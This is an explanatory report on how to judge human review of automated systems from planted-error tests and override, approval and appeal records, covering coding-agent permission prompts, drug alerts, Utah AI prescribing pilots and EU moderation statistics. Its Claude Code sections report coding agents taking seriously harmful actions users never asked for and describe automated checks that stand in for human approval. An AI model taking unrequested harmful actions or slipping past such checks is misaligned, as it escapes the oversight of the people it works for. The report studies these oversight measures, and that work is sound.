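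The experiments tested only for errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from a system, as when a proctor upholds a fake signal. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish these from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. To measure errors of omission, Duolingo would have to stage some cheating, suppress the signal and see whether proctors noticed anyway. It could also stage cheating with the signal left on to measure how often proctors reject valid signals, a rate missing from the calculation above.

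### Dangerous commands in a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user must approve many of these commands before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review such commands.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

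The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the tester rejected 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. The testers rejected only about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that got past the check. If the same people had reviewed everything the check allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0 per cent for the check alone to 89.6 per cent. They might have done somewhat better in practice, because the check would have spared them most of the routine prompts.

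The testers also got worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". An operator who counted only rejections would see them fall and might think that the agent had become safer.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison of early and late figures is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared.

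Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the study in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, a change meant partly to let Claude work for longer without interruption. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study, so the 89 per cent isn't enough to judge the check overall.

The testers also worked in a test environment where they had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. So 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands developers would catch on their own machines. The figure is still worrying for any operator whose staff approve an agent's actions one after another, such as changes to a shop's help pages.

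### Reviewing drafts, ratings and claims

Some studies come closer to ordinary editing. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, even though they had far more expertise than editors of product texts usually have and a mistake could have harmed a patient.

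*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. When asked directly, the experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct assessments, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings of the videos at similar rates whether the AI was wrong (21 per cent) or right (17 per cent). An operator who logged only the revisions would have learned almost nothing about the AI's accuracy. It may be worth giving editors a button to flag text that looks wrong, as well as one to change it.

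Reviewers may also agree with each other because they have all seen the same AI verdict. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI judges looked for faults in AI-made video adverts, and five people decided which findings to accept. They accepted 75 per cent of the findings about how the product looked. When reviewers labelled adverts without seeing the findings, their labels supported only 46 per cent of the judges' findings. Without the AI, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty than a colleague did. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer marked 59 per cent of scenes as faulty, close to the 64 per cent that others marked on the same adverts.

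Some of the extra findings may have been real faults that people missed on their own. Even so, an operator who re-reviews accepted texts to estimate missed errors should hide the AI's verdict from the second reviewer, or both reviewers may make the same mistake.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people fact-check claims the AI was unsure about. Showing the AI's verdict helped when the verdict was right but hurt when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence the AI had found, next to ordinary search results, also helped when the AI was right, but didn't hurt when it was wrong. This may be because the evidence was often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

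In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked debt-collection cases in which the court might rule without hearing from the debtor. Those with an AI assistant that cited the documents worked faster and made 47 to 62 per cent fewer errors on three of the legal requirements than those without it. The product-text service could similarly show editors the line of the data sheet that gives the kettle's capacity, without a label saying that the text is probably correct.

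### When people override too much

People can also trust an AI system too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid online participants to judge whether statements were true. They showed participants the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. When the model was confident, participants were less accurate than they would have been if they had followed it.

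The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to the AI and how much to their own impressions. They found that people weighted the AI about right but were too sure of themselves, so distrust of the AI doesn't explain the result. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so the same people can check too little and override too much.

Needless overrides are especially harmful when a system is usually right. Suppose an AI judges 95 of 100 statements correctly, and a reviewer reverses 10 per cent of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. The reviewer fixes 2.5 errors and creates 9.5, so accuracy falls from 95 to 88 per cent. The reviewer's 50 per cent catch rate would look respectable in a planted-error test, even though the answers would be more accurate without the reviewer.

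The best design in the experiment was to let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. Telling people the AI's view of those uncertain statements added almost nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. However, the participants were untrained, and professional fact-checkers might add more.

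### How planted errors differ from real ones

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the fake images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were more common when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65 per cent) than in a bag (8 per cent).

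Unrealistic fakes can inflate the catch rate, and they may also teach screeners to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons. Planted errors in text could have similar giveaways. If an engineer always types "1.7 litres" where the model writes "1.7 L", editors will soon recognise the engineer's work. But an engineer who invents clever mistakes that the model never makes will get a catch rate that is too low.

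A sensible remedy is to reuse real errors. When an audit finds a wrong text, the operator can save the uncorrected version and put it into the review queue a month later. This keeps the style and the kind of mistake realistic, but the saved texts will contain only errors that an auditor found.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise particular planted items. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores on fake images rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or seen the same images too often, and the data can't separate these explanations. As more screeners scored near the maximum, the scores became less useful for telling them apart. A basic level of reliability required 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

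Testing can change the behaviour it measures. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for a target that appeared only occasionally. When the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a target, the students also found more of the ordinary targets, without raising more false alarms. This seemed to happen because targets now felt more common.

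In one version of the experiment, the students searched for both T and O, but the same letter appeared on all the extra screens. They improved only at finding that letter. Searching for letters is very different from editing, but the result suggests a risk for the product-text service. If the service plants only wrong capacities, editors may learn to check capacities, and the measured catch rate will rise while they overlook as many missing safety warnings as before.

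An operator may welcome the extra vigilance, and the FAA introduced its fake images partly for that purpose. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. If the service tests its editors for two weeks and then stops, they may start missing more errors again.

Secrecy avoids some of these effects but is hard to maintain. Duolingo's proctors didn't know about the fake signals in early 2025, but anyone who has since read the paper knows the company uses them. The operator also has to control who can see which items are planted. *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) criticised the FAA for having no controls over the restricted passwords to its fake-image software.

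Immediate feedback creates another problem, because a screener who learns from the software that a suspicious object is not one of its fakes may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests with real objects, which also cover bag searches and pat-downs. The product-text service could similarly submit a data sheet for an invented product, written so that it is likely to mislead the model. The resulting text would go through the same automatic checks, review queue and editing as any other, so the service would learn whether the whole process stops the error, even if the text never reaches an editor.

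## Override and approval records from systems in use

Usage logs cover far more decisions than any experiment with planted errors, and the people in them are doing their own work. But a log usually records only what someone decided, so the operator needs other evidence to find out whether the decision was right.

### What Claude Code's users reject

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 3 per cent of the permission prompts they see for single commands and 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes for tasks.

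Anthropic takes the low rejection rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. This doesn't follow from the rate alone, because most commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. If users caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, a rejection rate of 3 per cent would be consistent with any share of dangerous commands from zero to 22 per cent.

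Plans are easier for users to judge than permission prompts. To decide whether a command is safe, the user has to understand it and imagine what could go wrong, perhaps a hundred times a day and in the middle of other work. With a plan, the user judges whether the agent has understood what they want, which they know better than anyone. They also see the plan before the work has started, when changes are easy to make.

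The 39 per cent figure suggests that people readily disagree with the agent when they can judge the question, although those who ask for plans may be more careful than other users. It isn't the share of mistakes that users catch, and it doesn't mean that plans are wrong 13 times as often as commands, because users may reject a plan with no mistakes when reading it gives them a better idea. The product-text service could apply this by asking editors to approve a one-page brief for each new product category, since an editor who approves 500 insurance texts one by one may never ask whether they should list the exclusions.

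Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules in effect allow any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off.

### Reading approvals and interruptions together

Users cannot reject a command that runs without a prompt, so the override rate's denominator excludes it. Suppose a user sees 100 prompts a day and rejects three, then writes a rule that approves the 60 most routine commands, none of which they would have rejected. The override rate rises from 3 per cent to 7.5 per cent (3 of 40), although neither the agent nor the user has changed. If the rule had covered the riskiest commands instead, the rate might have fallen to zero.

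Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

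An operator needs both figures. Suppose, for example, that two users each run an agent for 100 turns, with ten commands per turn. Every command needs approval unless the user has switched the prompts off. Both users reject 3 per cent of the prompts they see.

| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that run without a prompt | 200 | 400 |
| Prompts | 800 | 600 |
| Rejected prompts | 24 | 18 |
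| Interrupted turns | 5 | 9 |
| Rejections and interruptions together | 29 | 27 |

The experienced user intervened about as often in total as the less experienced one, but rejected a quarter less often and interrupted nearly twice as often. Counting only rejections or only interruptions would therefore be misleading.

Rejecting a command stops it from running, so it gives more protection than an interruption, which may come after the damage is done. This difference often matters little in coding. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public API, the service through which other companies use its models, are irreversible.

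Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the company also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more help, and new users see the prompts by default. The comparison is also partly between heavy and light users, because the data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in February must have averaged about five a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a less flattering conclusion from the same figures, that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

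Many interruptions aren't overrides in the usual sense. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user had enough help to carry on alone. An operator who counted every interruption as an error would badly overestimate the error rate.

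The agent's own questions also affect how often users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. If a new version asks more questions, users will probably need to interrupt it less, even if the decisions it makes without asking are no better.

The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions would be much weaker evidence of progress without the rise in success, which would be unlikely if the staff had merely stopped paying attention.

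But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and it may have overlooked the same errors as the staff. The success figure covers only the hardest tasks, so it can't rule out that people let more mistakes through on easier ones. To check, Anthropic could ask engineers to re-examine a random sample of finished work from both periods without telling them which period each piece came from.

### What doctors' overrides mean

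Prescribing software can warn a doctor about a new order, for example because two drugs interact, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49 to 96 per cent for interaction warnings in different health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. It concludes that rates this high effectively cancel the safety benefit of the warnings, but this depends on which warnings doctors override.

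One large academic hospital in the same review averaged 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 per cent of them, or about 44 of the 48, clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode exactly those 44 would make no mistakes, but would have the same 92 per cent override rate as one who chose 44 at random and so overrode, on average, more than three of the four important alerts.

The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer alerts. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, 12 would remain per admission, eight of them still insignificant. Doctors who overrode only the insignificant alerts would then have an override rate of 67 per cent, compared with 92 per cent before the redesign. A fall of 25 points would therefore not show that doctors had become more careful.

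Reviewers have to compare each decision with the patient's record to tell good overrides from bad ones. The hospital's review of the alerts is a useful first step, but it doesn't show how doctors responded to the important ones. Alert fatigue may make those responses worse. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss true alerts as well.

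Recording the reasons for overrides helps, because a user can override an alert without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they chose a reason that put the decision off, saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The alert may have been right in many of these cases. But the reasons come from a fixed list, and a doctor who just wants to dismiss the alert could also choose "will review chart", so an operator would have to check whether the doctor reviewed it.

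An override rate can be steady overall but differ widely between groups of clinicians. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. From 2020 to 2024, the yearly override rate stayed between 34 and 40 per cent, a variation that chance could explain. But clinicians in emergency care overrode 4 per cent of these alerts, while those in family and internal medicine overrode 52 per cent.

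Prior use of the drug may be a reason. In the same data, clinicians overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who already had such a painkiller on record, and 37 of 949 (about 4 per cent) for all other patients. Family doctors may see more patients who have taken the drug for years without trouble, which would be a sensible reason to override, or they may renew old prescriptions without much thought. Clinicians also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the patients whose genes slow the drug's breakdown most (30 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the rest), so they weren't ignoring the alerts' content entirely.

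Sometimes people override an alert because the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It appeared if a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part, when the doctor could do nothing useful in response. Overriding it was the right response, so a high override rate was a good reason to examine the alert's design.

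The design also affects how often people comply. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital where software checked prescriptions at three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 per cent and reminders stopped 1 per cent. Some of this difference may be because the levels cover different problems. Across all three levels, the system stopped 33 per cent of nearly 124,000 flagged prescriptions. If the hospital had turned 20,000 of the warnings into reminders, and doctors had treated them like the other reminders, that share would have dropped to 24 per cent without any change in the prescriptions or the doctors' judgement.

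### A fault in a child-welfare tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses administrative records to give each report a risk score, and it selects a default decision for some scores. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that high-risk reports default to an investigation, while reports scoring 1 to 12 default to no investigation if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override these defaults and regularly do.

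Some time after the launch, the county learned that the software had been miscalculating some of the tool's inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases. Without having to plant errors themselves, researchers could calculate the correct score, compare it with the score on the screen, and see whether staff had followed the wrong one.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova use the fault to study what they call corrective overrides. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when it had misestimated the risk. They had heard or read the caller's account, which gave them information the score lacked and may have helped them notice when a score looked wrong. The result is good evidence that people can compensate for a faulty system in real work, even when the decisions matter far more than a product text.

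This doesn't show that the screeners caught most of the errors. Many of the scores were only slightly wrong, and a screener who disregards a slightly wrong score may be making the decision they would have made anyway. The comparison also uses the corrected score as the standard, but even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular child's safety.

Experience may also affect override rates. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that staff who joined the call centre after the tool arrived followed its scores more closely than those who had worked there before. An office's override rate could therefore fall as it replaces experienced screeners, even if the tool stays the same. An operator can check for this by computing separate rates for people who learned the job with and without the tool.

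### Using the record to loosen review

Anthropic used its records to argue for less human approval. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans run in auto mode by default, so an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Gomes and McPeak describe a similar feature in the coding tool Cursor and give much the same reason for it: people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

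At the 3 per cent rejection rate, users give up an estimated three rejections per 100 prompts on average, some of which would have been needless. It matters most whether the automated check stops the harmful commands among those three. An operator considering such a change could run past rejected items through the new check and count how many it blocks.

Besides its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

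This supports the change, but less strongly than the two percentages suggest. Users at the time had chosen auto mode, and they may have been more careful or had safer projects. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the second figure would be lower even with just as much harm. Anthropic doesn't give the rate of harmful actions among all sessions.

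Auto mode adds checking for users whose broad rules let the agent run almost any command. It suspends those rules, so the commands go through the automated check. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The rejection rates before and after such a change are not comparable. If users now see a prompt mainly when the check has found a problem, they will probably reject far more than 3 per cent of prompts, even if the agent has not become more dangerous.

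### Utah's prescription pilots

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a Utah pilot that reduces physician review in stages. An AI from Nolla Health chooses skin treatments for adults with acne from a list of preapproved options. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. In the final stage, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

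The first stage can reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. If 1 prescription in 100 is wrong, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 contain no error. If physicians notice only half of the errors, the chance that they override none rises to 61 per cent.

Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure could partly reflect automation bias if the clinicians saw the recommendations before deciding for themselves. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and states that the agreement is not an endorsement by the state.

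Override figures from an older Utah pilot are already public. In that pilot, an AI from Doctronic has assessed requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the first phase must show consistent safety before doctors can switch to reviewing prescriptions after they are issued. The letter responded to concerns about the pilot from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

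TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, who considered 31 per cent of these referrals too cautious.

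Physicians disagreed with the AI in about 15 per cent of all cases. In 6.5 per cent they wanted more information before a renewal, and in 8.7 per cent they thought the AI should have approved one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If this halved the needless referrals but raised doubtful renewals from 6.5 to 7.5 per cent of cases, total disagreement would fall to about 12 per cent even though the more dangerous kind had become more common. Each kind of disagreement should have its own rate, ideally weighted by possible harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic rates each disagreement for medical risk, and the reported cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

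A second physician examined only the cases in which the first had wanted more information before a renewal. Agreement rose from 91 to 97 per cent when a renewal was counted as appropriate if either physician approved it. The second review could only raise the figure, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had accepted. If a second physician had rejected 7 per cent of those, the new disagreements would have roughly offset the six-point gain. Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and that the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

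After seven months, the renewal pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician authorising every request. Utah hadn't yet loosened the review despite the high published agreement rate.

The acne pilot's last stage will produce much less evidence each week. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week, 1 per cent are wrong and the physicians notice half of the errors. They would override a wrong prescription about once every ten weeks. The chance of no such override in three months would be 27 per cent, or 7 per cent if the error rate had doubled.

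## Appeals and reversals in social media moderation

On social media, the user who posted the content is often the first person to examine an automated removal. Correcting a mistake then depends on whether that user complains and how the platform handles the complaint. EU law requires platforms to publish figures on complaints and how they handle them, so the public record of reversed decisions is unusually large.

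### From removal to reversal

Suppose a platform's software mistakes a holiday photo for pornography and removes it. The platform must tell the user why. It also sends a record of the decision, without the photo or the user's name, to a public database that the European Commission has run since September 2023.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rules for this second review. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must restore the photo without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so software may not settle a complaint alone.

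A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. Platforms have to deal with that body in good faith, but its decisions don't bind them.

Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, in which case a reversal means taking the post down. Other complaints concern suspended accounts or lost advertising income, and users can contest decisions by human moderators as well as by software. A platform's overall reversal rate combines all these cases, so it would be a poor estimate of the software's error rate even if everyone complained.

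### What platforms have to publish

Article 15 of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires platforms to report at least once a year how many complaints they received, what the complaints were about, how long decisions took and how many decisions they reversed. They must also publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and "possible rate of error". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must report every six months and break accuracy down by language.

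At first, each platform chose its own format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for data from 1 July 2025. Platforms now count how many contested decisions they upheld, reversed or partly reversed, and how many complaints ended without a decision. For automated removals, they report three measures:

- Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules.
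- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post up.

The regulation names these measures but leaves each platform to choose and describe its method of calculating them.

Accuracy is less informative than precision or recall because most posts don't break the rules. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and the software removes 542 posts, 520 of them correctly. Its precision is 96 per cent and its recall is 52 per cent, the same figures Facebook reported for late 2025. But the software made only 502 errors (22 wrong removals and 480 misses), so its accuracy rounds to 100 per cent, which Facebook also reported.

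### Reversal totals and stated accuracy

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 per cent of moderation decisions on their own terms rather than on the law, so most reversals probably mean that a platform had misapplied its own rules.

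The accuracy figures look much better. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them from the first reports in the new format, which cover July to December 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
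| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (adverts) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube probably calculated these two figures differently, which makes them hard to compare. Taken literally, they would mean that its software finds 3 in every 2,000 rule-breaking videos but almost every rule-breaking advert.

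TikTok's recall has a similar problem. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in those six months, and that automated systems dealt with 93.8 per cent of violating content before human review. The recall in the table is also 93.8 per cent. If TikTok used this share as its recall, it may have left out rule-breaking posts that neither its software nor its staff ever found, although recall is supposed to account for them.

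TikTok's stated precision of 97.6 per cent implies that 2.4 per cent of its automated removals were wrong. The error rate appears higher in its worldwide figures. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* states that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos from October to December 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8 per cent. Each genuine reversal corrects a wrongful removal, so at least 4.8 per cent of the removals seem to have been wrongful.

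But the two figures cover different content. The worldwide figure covers videos, including those that people removed. The EU total includes comments for the first time, which probably explains much of the rise from the 27.8 million removals that TikTok (2025) reported for the first half of the year. For example, if 28 million of the 112 million items were videos and similar content, with 4.8 per cent wrongly removed, and the other 84 million were comments, with 1.6 per cent wrongly removed, the overall error rate would be the 2.4 per cent that TikTok reported. A platform can therefore lower its reported error rate by counting more content that is easy to judge.

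### How high precision and many reversals can coexist

A platform can have both a precision of 97 per cent and a reversal rate of 30 per cent, because precision is calculated over everything the platform removed, while the reversal rate covers only the removals that users contested.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 30,000 of them wrongly. Half of the wronged users appeal, filing 15,000 appeals. Of the 970,000 users whose posts did break the rules, 3.6 per cent also appeal, perhaps because they misread the rules or because appealing is easy. That adds 34,920 appeals. If the platform reverses only the wrongful removals, it grants 15,000 of 49,920 appeals, or 30 per cent.

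In general, if w is the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wronged users who appeal and b the share of other users who appeal, then

reversal rate = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b)

The table changes the numbers one or two at a time.

| Wrongful removals per million | Wronged users who appeal | Other users who appeal | Precision | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 50% | 3.6% | 97% | 30% |
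| 30,000 | 25% | 3.6% | 97% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 10% | 3.6% | 97% | 8% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 10% | 97% | 13% |
| 60,000 | 25% | 3.6% | 94% | 31% |

If wronged users stop appealing, the reversal rate falls from 30 to 8 per cent even though the software makes as many mistakes as before. Users might give up because the form is hard to find, because earlier appeals failed, or because the answer would come too late, as with a post about a concert that night. The rate also falls if appealing becomes so easy that many more people contest correct removals, although every wronged user who appeals still gets their post back. In the last row, wrongful removals have doubled but wronged users appeal half as often, so the reversal rate has barely changed.

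The formula can also be used to check whether published figures are plausible together. A platform with TikTok's stated precision would have a 30 per cent reversal rate if users whose content was removed wrongly were about 17 times as likely to appeal as those whose content was removed correctly, for example 52 per cent against 3 per cent. That is possible, since the first group has more reason to complain. A platform could check the ratio by auditing a random sample of its removals and comparing how often each group appealed.

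Precision itself may depend on appeals. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023), the company's first under the Act, described the outcomes of users' appeals as the relevant measure of its automated moderation. If a platform counts every removal as correct unless a user gets it reversed, the software in the example would have an apparent precision of 98.5 per cent instead of 97. If only a tenth of wronged users appealed, that figure would rise to 99.7 per cent. The platform would seem to improve on both measures because users had stopped appealing.

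The number of appeals can also fail to reflect a large change in removals. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes such a case at Meta. In late 2024, the company's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled.

Davy takes the extra successes as a sign that Meta had wrongly acted against more content, but doesn't calculate how much more. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish its reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. The new EU reports also include precision, but only for automated decisions, and each platform calculates it using its own method.

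### YouTube's shift to automated removal in 2020

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers to check. In March 2020, the pandemic kept many reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company let the software remove more videos by itself, even though this would take down more harmless ones. Removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to check would have left more harmful videos online. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, where removals more than tripled.

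The table compares the first full quarter under this policy with the quarter before. The removal figures come from Tubefilter (2020), and the appeal and reinstatement figures come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
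| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements per 100 removals | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Users contested about the same share of removals, but the share of those appeals that succeeded doubled. We would expect this if the software removed more harmless videos, as YouTube had said in advance it would. If users were as likely as before to appeal a wrongful removal, the share of removals that were wrong roughly doubled.

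Wrongful removals on YouTube may have risen by more than reinstatements did, because creators had less reason to appeal. YouTube stopped issuing strikes, the formal warnings that can lead to creators losing their channels, for most videos that it removed without human review. Unsuccessful appeals fell from about 2.0 to 1.4 per 100 removals, and creators whose videos were wrongly removed may also have become less likely to appeal.

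The number of wrongful removals is very uncertain. If half of the wronged creators appealed and all of them succeeded, YouTube wrongly removed about 320,000 videos that quarter, or 3 per cent of all removals. If only a tenth appealed, the number was 1.6 million, or 14 per cent.

Appeals may have replaced only a small part of the missing human review. YouTube says its reviewers normally clear millions of software-flagged videos each quarter. These overrides happen before removal, without the creator having to ask. In the lockdown quarter, YouTube restored 161,000 videos on appeal. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because YouTube doesn't say how many of the flagged videos it removed without review. But an appeal can correct a removal only if the creator notices it and cares enough about the video to fill in a form.

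The episode has some obvious flaws as a natural experiment. YouTube made its software stricter while reducing human review, so the figures show the combined effect. It also put extra staff on appeals, who may have judged them differently. The pandemic probably changed what people uploaded, and the first quarter includes the start of the new policy. Even so, a doubling of the reversal rate would be hard to explain without a fall in precision.

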